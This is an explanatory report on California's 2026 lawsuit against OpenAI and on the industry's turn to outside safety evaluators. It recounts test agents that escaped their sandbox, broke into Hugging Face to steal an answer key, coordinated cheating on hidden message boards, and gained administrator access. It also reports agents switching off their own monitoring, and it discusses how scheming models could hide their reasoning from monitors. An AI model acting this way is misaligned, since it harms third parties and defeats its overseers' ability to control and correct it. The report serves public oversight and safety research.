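# Industry safety moves after California sued OpenAI in November 2026

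## The California lawsuit against OpenAI and the events behind it

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The suit concerns a July incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The same day, OpenAI named four outside organisations that would assess its safety work from inside the company. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on model development, and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human ability. The lawsuit is the only one of these moves that can result in a binding order against OpenAI.

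An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a terminal. A chatbot replies to a question with text, while an agent told to repair a program can open the files, change them, run the program and try again if it still fails. The companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, are known as frontier laboratories. They test new models before release, partly to learn how much damage a model could do. They run the riskier tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment that should prevent an agent from reaching the internet or the company's other machines.

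Alignment is the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend. An agent that copies the answers to a test because that is easier than solving the problems is misaligned, even if it has no malice. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot promptly stop or correct it. An agent that cheats inside a working sandbox is misaligned but still under control. In July 2026, OpenAI agents cheated and got out of their sandbox.

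### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. City & State Pennsylvania (2026) reported that in July OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and of an unreleased, "even more capable" model. OpenAI wanted the agents to work through a set of cybersecurity problems inside a sandbox. According to OpenAI's explanation, reported by KQED, the agents instead got onto the open internet, inferred that Hugging Face might be storing the solutions, and broke in to get them.

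Nobody involved seems to dispute that the intrusion was meant to obtain test answers. Hugging Face's own investigation pointed to that purpose, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August that the intrusion was meant "to steal an answer key" (Pennsylvania Attorney General, 2026). So the agents used means that OpenAI had never approved to pursue the goal it had given them, a good score.

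California alleges in the lawsuit that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and that roughly 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026). The count of about 17,600 separate actions in the attack has firmer support, because Hugging Face reconstructed it from its own logs for 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face estimates that the agents spent about two and a half days inside its infrastructure.

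The agents reached five customer datasets at Hugging Face. The company found no effect on any other models, datasets, hosted applications or packages that its customers use, Xinhua reported. OpenAI has said that the incident did not affect customer data, which is consistent with Hugging Face's account if OpenAI meant its own customers, as it probably did. The agents also compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure on their way out, OpenAI acknowledged in a report of 26 August.

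OpenAI's agents had already escaped once before the July incident, according to an account the company gave at a computer security conference in Las Vegas in early August, summarised by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Through May and June, agents that should have been answering test questions exchanged notes on a hidden message board about how to cheat, and they eventually found a way onto the internet. Staff spotted the escape and cleaned up the compromised system. Two days later agents got out again, and nobody at OpenAI noticed. The company shut the agents down only after the attack on Hugging Face. This is probably the most awkward part of the record for OpenAI, because the company's own account shows that its staff had already seen the containment fail once.

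According to Boone's (2026) Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, eight days after the last action recorded in Hugging Face's logs, and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident". By its own account, OpenAI did not detect the attack and learned of it days later from Hugging Face.

### What California alleges

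Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, filed the case in San Francisco Superior Court in the name of the People of the State of California. When OpenAI reorganised as a for-profit business in October 2025, Bonta had announced that he had negotiated concessions ensuring, among other things, that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan*, 2025).

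California Attorney General Bonta titled his filing *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit parent; OpenAI Group PBC, the for-profit company; and 100 unnamed "Does", standard placeholders that let a plaintiff add parties later. Bonta pleads his facts "based on information and belief", meaning that the state believes them but has not yet proved them.

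He relies on two parts of California law. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, so the court would look at how OpenAI ran its business and what it told people about it. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community, or a substantial number of people, hold in common. For that claim, the court would consider the danger itself and who should have to remove it.

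Bonta's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew its models could find new weaknesses in computer networks and exploit them without help, and that they behave unpredictably and sometimes take destructive or deceptive routes to finish a task. He also says that OpenAI puts safeguards on the models it sells, but omits or removes them during training and experiments. Testers learn little about how well a model can hack if it refuses to try, but working without those safeguards leaves the sandbox and the people watching it as the main protection for everybody outside. In the weeks before July, Bonta alleges, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already left the testing environment and were misusing other people's systems.

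OpenAI has conceded much of this in its August account of the earlier escapes and in its admission that Hugging Face had to tell it about the attack. It has not conceded the California Attorney General's claim that the attack resulted from an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. He also objects to talk of "rogue" AI, which he regards as a science-fiction story that draws attention away from decisions people made. His objection matters because OpenAI was merely unlucky if nobody could have foreseen what the agents did, but someone can be held responsible if staff knowingly tested dangerous models in an insecure environment.

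In the deception claim, Bonta alleges that OpenAI was failing to follow its own internal policies while assuring customers and the public that it robustly monitored its models and tested them in secure sandboxes, under strict control and constant oversight. According to Boone, he also cites OpenAI's later report that agents in use inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a research report it published a month after that, which found that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Both came out after July, so they can show that the danger continues, but not that OpenAI's earlier assurances were false when it made them.

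Bonta alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the Hugging Face attack one of "80 known incidents".

It would be a mistake to read that as 80 attacks on the scale of July. The figure counts losses of control in testing, and an agent that slips out of a sandbox and touches nothing of value could belong in the count along with one that breaks into another company. How serious the fifty or so undisclosed cases were decides how much the gap proves. Some of the known ones were serious enough. Stanciuc (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*, lists the earlier cases in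 the complaint:

- RubyGems, a public repository of software packages. The state alleges that agents uploaded thousands of packages in May and June, and EconoTimes adds that RubyGems suspended new registrations for several days in May, while its administrators removed more than 500 packages.
- DseWiki, a German website, where agents allegedly made roughly 17,000 edits over the same two months.
- The Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia.
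- Australian government websites, from which agents took data. Bonta refers to foreign government databases that hold sensitive health information.
- OpenAI itself, where agents obtained administrator access to critical systems, including the one that stores the company's passwords and keys.

Stanciuc writes that OpenAI has warned dozens more organisations that its agents got into their systems. The state alleges that in some of those cases the agents reached staff files containing names, addresses and dates of birth.

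Fortune (2026) reported in September that researchers independent of both OpenAI and the attorney general's office had traced OpenAI's agents to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, where the agents made close to 30 edits and left links to help each other with tasks. The researchers also found text-sharing sites where agents had swapped more than 100 messages about a problem in Iowa cancer statistics, and linked some activity to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University. Most of this activity was minor, but it matters to the case for two reasons. The researchers found it without relying on either party's word, and the cancer statistics problem had nothing to do with hacking, so the agents apparently left their assigned workspace outside tests of cyber skills too.

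Bonta's last complaint is that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. His office announced an inquiry in September and served the company with a subpoena, a legally binding demand for information, on 30 September. He alleges that it received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outside parties. He accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details of "the full universe of incidents" known to the company. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, treats this alleged obstruction as the central issue in the suit. However, by Bonta's own account, OpenAI did give his office the total of 80, though it withheld the underlying details. Whether this was obstruction depends on what his office demanded by subpoena and on any legal objections OpenAI raised.

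Bonta also writes that OpenAI's next models are far more capable than those on the market, and that the company is racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. He quotes a warning by current and former OpenAI employees of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". A court could find that OpenAI broke the law in July without accepting that forecast. The forecast matters more for the remedy, because a potentially worse failure strengthens the case for an order now rather than a fine afterwards.

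### What California wants from the court

Reports of the complaint by Xinhua and by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, set out what the state is asking for:

- an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, requiring OpenAI to end the alleged unlawful practices;
- an order to abate the public nuisance, that is, to remove the source of the danger;
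- civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law, against each defendant;
- restitution, meaning the return of money or property that OpenAI improperly obtained;
- disgorgement, meaning the surrender of any profits that OpenAI made from the alleged violations.

The size of the penalties depends on what the court counts as one violation. If it counted only 80 losses of control, once against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, a negligible sum for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted every customer OpenAI misled, a million customers would mean $2.5 billion for each defendant. Disgorgement is just as hard to estimate, because the alleged misconduct took place in testing, and somebody would have to work out how much of OpenAI's profits came from testing unsafely.

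The two orders are the more consequential requests, and Boone presents the suit as an effort to make OpenAI change how it does business. As reported, the orders would broadly require OpenAI to stop the unlawful practices and end the nuisance, without specifying how strong a sandbox must be or how many people must monitor it. If California wins, a judge will have to define "adequate safeguards" in terms that an engineer can follow and a court can check. Any steps OpenAI has voluntarily taken by then may affect how much is left to order.

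In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the press release announcing the suit, California Attorney General Bonta's office argues that the burden should fall on OpenAI because the public should not have to bear the cost of protecting itself from the company's "unsafe experiments". The argument fits what happened at RubyGems, which had no part in OpenAI's tests but whose administrators still had to close registrations and remove packages.

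### OpenAI's reply and the state of the case

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that the company takes misalignment seriously and will keep working with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the whole industry. In a fuller version of the statement, which Smalley reproduces, OpenAI says that since July it has published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published a separate independent one, notified the affected organisations, strengthened safeguards across its research systems, and set up a framework for identifying and disclosing further cases of misalignment.

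Considerable evidence supports the claim about other laboratories. Meta announced on 6 August that one of its models had accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, and an item carried by SHOOTonline noted that Anthropic had also described models going beyond their instructions to get onto the web. Four advocacy groups made a similar point when they sued on 12 November, four days before Bonta filed. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX alongside OpenAI, and cites, among other incidents, a false report that an Anthropic model submitted to the Philadelphia police. Johnson adds that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has told Congress that many frontier companies mostly rely on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions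 to restrain them.

The argument that other laboratories also lost control of agents answers only part of this complaint. It helps OpenAI on the question of culture, because if several laboratories with different managements had the same problem within a few months, the cause is less likely to be peculiar to OpenAI. It does little against the deception claim, which concerns what OpenAI told people about its own sandboxes, and nothing against the claim that OpenAI withheld information under subpoena. It may even hurt OpenAI on foreseeability, since a careful laboratory plans for a problem that every laboratory knows about. However, most of the public disclosures came after July, so they are weak evidence of what OpenAI's competitors knew before then.

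No court has ruled on any of this. The most recent public development is Bonta's weekly newsletter of 22 November, in which he wrote that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). News coverage up to early December includes no report of a formal answer from OpenAI, a motion to dismiss or a hearing. This is expected at this stage, because a defendant in a California civil case ordinarily has 30 days to respond after being served. Even if the state served OpenAI on the day it sued, a response would not be due until 16 December.

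## What the laboratories had promised before the lawsuit

When Bonta sued on 16 November, the two main ideas in that month's safety announcements had been public for about two months. They were that outsiders should examine a laboratory's safety work with roughly the access an employee has, and that laboratories should slow down if their safety methods fall behind their models. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic argued for both in September 2026, and at the end of that month leaders of six companies signed a White House accord that included outside checks.

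Most of the statements the laboratories published that September were proposals, which only asked other people to act. A few were promises, and a company that breaks a public promise mainly risks its reputation. Laws, court orders and contracts create duties that somebody can enforce, but none of these statements created a new legal duty to admit assessors or to slow down.

### Pachocki's call for voluntary slowdowns

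In *An Alien Mind*, an essay OpenAI published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) wrote that internal results made him strongly expect that AI progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He worried that nobody was prepared for the consequences.

Much of Pachocki's concern comes from a weakness in how OpenAI supervises its models. The models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and OpenAI monitors this chain of thought for signs of misalignment. The method depends on OpenAI rewarding a model for its results while trying not to reward or punish the reasoning itself, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan there. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI can rely on this less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which OpenAI often does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating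 their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing it down.

He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Scaling here means training models with ever more computing power.

The essay contains one promise about slowing down, that OpenAI will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Pachocki gave no measurement or threshold for when this would be needed, so an outsider would struggle to tell whether OpenAI had kept its word. He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become commonplace "until shared safety bars are established". Eventually he wanted companies' own safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, to become "widely mandated safety bars" that auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.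 He did not say how high the bars should be, and he did not propose a numerical limit until November.

Pachocki also gave reasons to keep going. He thought the best argument for training smarter models quickly was the need to defend against other AI, and he wrote that OpenAI was directing its research toward recursive self-improvement because he saw no other way to stay at the frontier. These reasons are consistent with wanting shared bars, since a laboratory that slows down alone may fall behind competitors that don't. But they also weaken his promise that OpenAI would hold back unilaterally, because the company would bear the full competitive disadvantage of keeping it.

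Three days later OpenAI took a related position on legislation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation", meaning rules that depend on what a model can do. He said OpenAI would continue to support state legislation until Congress acts. He was promising to lobby for such rules, not to follow them before they applied.

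### The promise of employee-like access

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a more specific commitment on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for wanting AI models to improve more slowly. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. The second was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

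Amodei presented that forecast as a worry, and he runs one of OpenAI's main competitors. But he acknowledged similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. So two months before California sued, the attack was already a stated reason for letting outsiders into the laboratories.

His plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first:

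- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would let an outside team work inside it. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, whatever its competitors did, and Amodei asked governments to require the same of the others.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is a proposal, and Amodei warned that some forms of it are "legally challenging" and need government support.
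- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones as far as possible. This is also a proposal, and one that no company could carry out.

Anthropic promised "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators". An embedded evaluator, or embedded assessor, is a member of an outside organisation who works inside a laboratory to examine its models and safety practices. In Amodei's plan, the evaluators would check whether the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and their training processes. The title of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, goes further than the promise, since "ongoing" access need not be permanent.

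Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their daily routines are similar, but bank supervisors have legal powers, while the evaluators Anthropic invites have only the access it agrees to give. That is a good reason for Amodei to want governments to make the arrangement compulsory.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, matched the pledge the same day and promised outside evaluators employee-level access. According to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI laboratory xAI, also responded favourably to Amodei's proposal. That response alone did not commit xAI to admitting outside evaluators.

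*Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) used "employee-level" for what Anthropic had called "employee-like" access. The difference probably matters little. Both phrases leave open which employee the company has in mind. A researcher who trains models can usually open files that a recruiter cannot, and even the researcher may know nothing about another team's project. The phrases also leave open what the assessor may publish. Employees ordinarily have to keep their employer's secrets, so a company could give an assessor everything its own researchers see and still keep it from the public. The later criticism of OpenAI's agreements with its four outside organisations is largely about these gaps.

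Karpf himself objected to the idea that the AI industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a stronger argument against coordinated limits than against embedded evaluators. A market leader that helps set limits for the whole industry may also be protecting its lead, whereas Anthropic itself bears the burden of letting outsiders read its files. Still, Anthropic chooses those outsiders, and Karpf's question about who should be in charge applies to that choice too.

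### OpenAI's terms for assessors

On 22 September OpenAI said it would open its models to independent scrutiny earlier in their development. It also published a document on what it wanted from assessors, written by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* that Ahmad set out four priority areas and seven principles, all based on two definitions.

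A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model that can be checked against evidence, such as "Agents in this sandbox cannot reach the internet." It should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines such claims into a structured argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, and it must state the risks and uncertainties that remain. If OpenAI had written a safety case for its July hacking tests, an assessor could have asked whether the claim about the sandbox still held after staff caught agents escaping from it.

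The first priority was independent assessment of the safety cases, covering training, evaluation, internal use and public release. OpenAI expected several assessors to divide this work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence holds up and whether staff followed the conditions in a safety case. They would also examine whether training rewards deception, bypassing restrictions, or reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without properly doing the task. The agents that broke into Hugging Face for test answers were attempting an extreme form of reward hacking.

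Another priority was testing the safeguards around a model. OpenAI wanted assessors to try jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and to check whether the safeguards stop it from giving people substantial help with cyber or biological threats. It also wanted authorised tests of how agents interact with access controls and sandboxes in realistic conditions. These agent tests would address the July failure more directly than another test of what a chatbot says to users.

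OpenAI offered "grey box access" for testing its safeguards. In security testing, a black-box tester sees only a system's inputs and outputs, while a white-box tester can inspect everything. Grey-box access falls between the two, so it is less than the employee-level access Altman offered, if he meant that phrase literally. Both offers could be sincere, because OpenAI planned to use several assessors and could give them different access for different jobs. But testing safeguards with grey-box access is not what Amodei described, and OpenAI's critics would be right to count the two separately.

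Ahmad's principles would also give laboratories time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and let them ask for redactions. Time for repairs is standard in computer security and easy to defend, since a report on an unfixed flaw can help attackers exploit it. The right to ask for redactions is harder to judge. It is weaker than a right to impose them, and its effect depends largely on who decides when the laboratory and the assessor disagree. Review before publication was not new at OpenAI, which said in its description of its external testing programme that it supported assessors in publishing detailed work "following confidentiality and accuracy review".

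Ahmad wrote that access should allow assessors to "reach their own conclusions about the effectiveness of our safeguards". This is a public promise of intellectual independence, but it does not by itself guarantee that their conclusions will be made public. The priorities and principles are mostly a proposal for how assessments should work. Altman had made a broader proposal the week before, arguing for pacing AI development, without stopping it, under a federal framework based on safety cases.

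### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which extended the promises beyond OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the accord's title does not refer only to systems that surpass humans. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker NVIDIA.

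The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working;
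- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The accord's requirement for an outside check is looser than Amodei's. A firm that visited once a year and read the documents a company gave it could count as an external auditor, without a desk in the building or an employee's access. But the accord lets the auditor report directly to the board, so a finding could have consequences inside the company even if the public never saw it. Amodei's short description of his first step did not include reporting to the board.

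Mascellino reported that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI firms should police themselves. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This describes the enforcement fairly but is a little unfair to the content, because the signatories publicly accepted that a laboratory's own checks are not enough. Anyone can now ask them who their outside evaluator is.

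### What the laboratories had done by early December

Anthropic began to carry out its promise on 15 October. It announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give "employee-like access" to a team from METR. It was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not hold shares in the company they assess.

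The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) reported the practical terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company gave up any veto over publication but kept the right to demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

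METR's first reports after that announcement, both dated 5 November, show how much a company can still withhold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are.

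METR stated that Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from these reports, which is far broader than the narrow categories in the October announcement. METR called the work a "high-access assessment", and the two sides may have agreed its terms separately from those for the embedded team. If the same terms covered both, Anthropic's description of them as narrow would be hard to defend. METR's references to each side's "rights" suggest that it had an agreement with the company. Such an agreement would be the closest thing to a binding duty in any of these arrangements, but it would not give the public a right to see anything.

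METR was nevertheless able to disagree publicly with Anthropic. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted Anthropic's view that the models of 15 July posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic had an obvious interest in avoiding the second finding, so its publication is some evidence that METR was independent, though readers still have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

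In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, audits and speed limits on recursive self-improvement. If Congress agreed, Anthropic could no longer end the evaluator arrangement whenever it became inconvenient, and its competitors would have to admit evaluators too.

OpenAI named its four outside organisations on 16 November, about two months after Altman's pledge. Google (the parent of Google DeepMind), Meta and xAI had each committed through the White House Accord to having an independent external auditor or evaluator, but not to embedding outsiders or giving them the same access as employees.

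## The four outside organisations working inside OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI named the four organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, they will independently evaluate the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. They will start with models that OpenAI is still training or using internally. Outside testers have more often worked on models that were nearly ready for release, and the argument for the new arrangement is that there are things those testers cannot see.

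### The case for working inside the laboratory

A laboratory saves copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and researchers can run an old one to see how the model behaved at that stage. Until recently, outside testers often received only the final checkpoint, shortly before the model's public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (29 September 2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

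The dates support this. In July, OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of two models. Apollo Research had tested one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing misaligned goals). Apollo's *Scheming research* lists that assessment under 9 July, the day the attack begins in Hugging Face's logs. OpenAI's agents had already escaped once by then. The other model was unreleased, so pre-release testing may not have reached it.

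Pre-release tests can also be very short. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of a later model, GPT-6 Astra, and could read the model's chain of thought on only two of them.

Apollo's September article gives three reasons why testing the finished model is not enough. First, laboratories use models internally, often long before release, and a misaligned model could do serious damage there, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Second, many risks depend as much on the company as on the model, including whether its monitors cover every place where agents run and how staff respond to an alert. OpenAI's staff caught one escape but missed another two days later, and no test of a model would have revealed that weakness. Third, some models can recognise that they are in a test. Apollo Research (2026) explained in May that such a model, if it can also deceive, may look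 harmless under evaluation and behave differently in real use.

Access to training also matters because faulty grading can teach a model the wrong behaviour. A model first learns to predict text in pretraining. The laboratory then uses post-training to shape how it behaves and solves tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader (usually another program) scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader gives full marks for a copied answer, for example, the model learns to copy.

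*We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments*, an essay by an Apollo researcher, explains why an assessor may need to look at the middle of this process. A scheming model can escape detection only if it hides its misbehaviour competently and nobody can make sense of its reasoning. When a model first learns to play along with its training for the sake of some other goal, it will probably need to spell out part of the plan in its chain of thought. By the final checkpoint, it may have learned to scheme without doing so. The essay puts the chance that scheming would follow this pattern, if it arose at all, at somewhat more than 50%. That is one researcher's guess, and the essay acknowledges that nobody has yet seen such a schemer emerge in the wild.

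The material an assessor gets limits what it can establish. With intermediate checkpoints, it can test the model's behaviour itself. With training data, it can check whether the model also misbehaved during training and was rewarded for it, which would be more worrying. A record of the developer's decisions shows how staff responded to warning signs. For example, staff who notice alarming reasoning might train the model on examples of nicer-sounding reasoning. Each correction may be sensible, but enough of them would more or less teach the model to keep alarming reasoning out of its chain of thought, which would undermine the monitoring method Pachocki described in September.

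Apollo's essay concedes that a laboratory's own staff know far more about its training than any outsider. But they have little commercial incentive to look for misbehaviour that doesn't harm the product, and outsiders have little reason to believe them if they report finding none. An independent assessor can read the confidential material and publish only the conclusion. It can also work while training continues, so the laboratory doesn't have to delay a release. Apollo wants to do this work itself, so its argument should be read with some caution. Still, the account of the summer's escapes comes from OpenAI and Hugging Face, and it fits Apollo's argument well.

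AI companies had given outside researchers access before. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and told it how the company used and monitored AI. METR designed the exercise to assess companies periodically, whether or not they were about to release anything. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

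Six days was a short time for that job. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and investigators could not learn from the messages alone how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported that METR wanted investigators of such incidents to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. The November pilots offer parts of this access, in some cases for weeks or months.

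### Apollo Research

Apollo Research, founded in 2023, is an evaluation organisation that specialises in deception by AI models. The British government's AI Safety Institute contracted it to develop tests for deception. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that a team of six will work within OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control, for example by switching off their own monitors to avoid supervision.

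The newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that OpenAI's announcement sets for Apollo to assess. In plainer words, they are:

- Training did not give the models an incentive to engage in subversion.
- Strong tests do not bring out subversion, even when testers deliberately try to provoke it.
- Models have not attempted subversion while OpenAI was using them internally.
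- If a model did reason about subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

Much of the rest depends on the last claim. If a model can plan without leaving readable traces, a clean record in tests and internal use is weak evidence that it has no hidden plans. Apollo will check an assumption that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, already doubts.

OpenAI has reported that agents inside the company were able to switch off monitoring, so the claim about internal use already looks hard to defend for some models. Apollo will have to decide whether an agent that switches off monitoring to finish a task is attempting subversion or is just careless about the rules, and whether the claim holds could depend on that decision.

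Apollo will work in two stages. For the first, OpenAI has promised it selected public and unreleased models, training checkpoints, relevant training data and the results of earlier evaluations. Apollo will also see records of how staff intervened in training, OpenAI's monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged, and will be able to talk to researchers who can provide context. This closely matches the types of access described in the training-run essay. The records of staff interventions are especially useful because Apollo can use them to check whether OpenAI removed the cause of a problem or only its visible signs.

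Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and one on evaluations, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect subversive reasoning. Each will describe its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any questions the team could not assess. OpenAI can ask for redactions, and in some cases must confirm what its employees said before Apollo can publish it.

The questions seem to have come largely from Apollo Research. On 1 October, more than six weeks before OpenAI's announcement, Apollo published *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, a post about four claims that it thinks every safety case must make. This counts in favour of Apollo's independence, since a company that wrote the questions for its own evaluation could leave out the hard ones.

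Apollo and OpenAI are also long-standing research partners. They have stress-tested OpenAI's training methods for preventing scheming and studied how models change their behaviour when they detect that they are being observed. In another joint project, they found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly prioritise satisfying a grader over following users' instructions, or even over the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. This experience should help Apollo work inside OpenAI, but it also means Apollo will be judging a partner and, in part, methods it helped to study.

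### METR

METR, the nonprofit that already has a team at Anthropic, will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It will look especially for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Of the four assessments, this one is the most closely related to the cheating that OpenAI's agents organised among themselves in May and June.

METR will be able to sample the run's checkpoints, records of individual attempts at tasks during training and evaluation, and records of OpenAI's misalignment monitoring. It can then compare what the monitors flagged with what the model did. Within the agreed access and resources, METR can set its own priorities, refine its searches and run experiments meant to draw out bad behaviour.

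That freedom matters because a large training run can contain far more attempts than anyone could read. Suppose a model did something alarming in one in every 10,000 attempts. A random sample of 1,000 attempts would have only about a 10% chance of including at least one case, and METR would need to sample about 30,000 for a 95% chance. A well-aimed search can do much better than random sampling, but only if the assessor can follow up what it finds. If OpenAI had fixed the list of searches in advance, METR would mostly have found the kinds of failure that OpenAI already had in mind.

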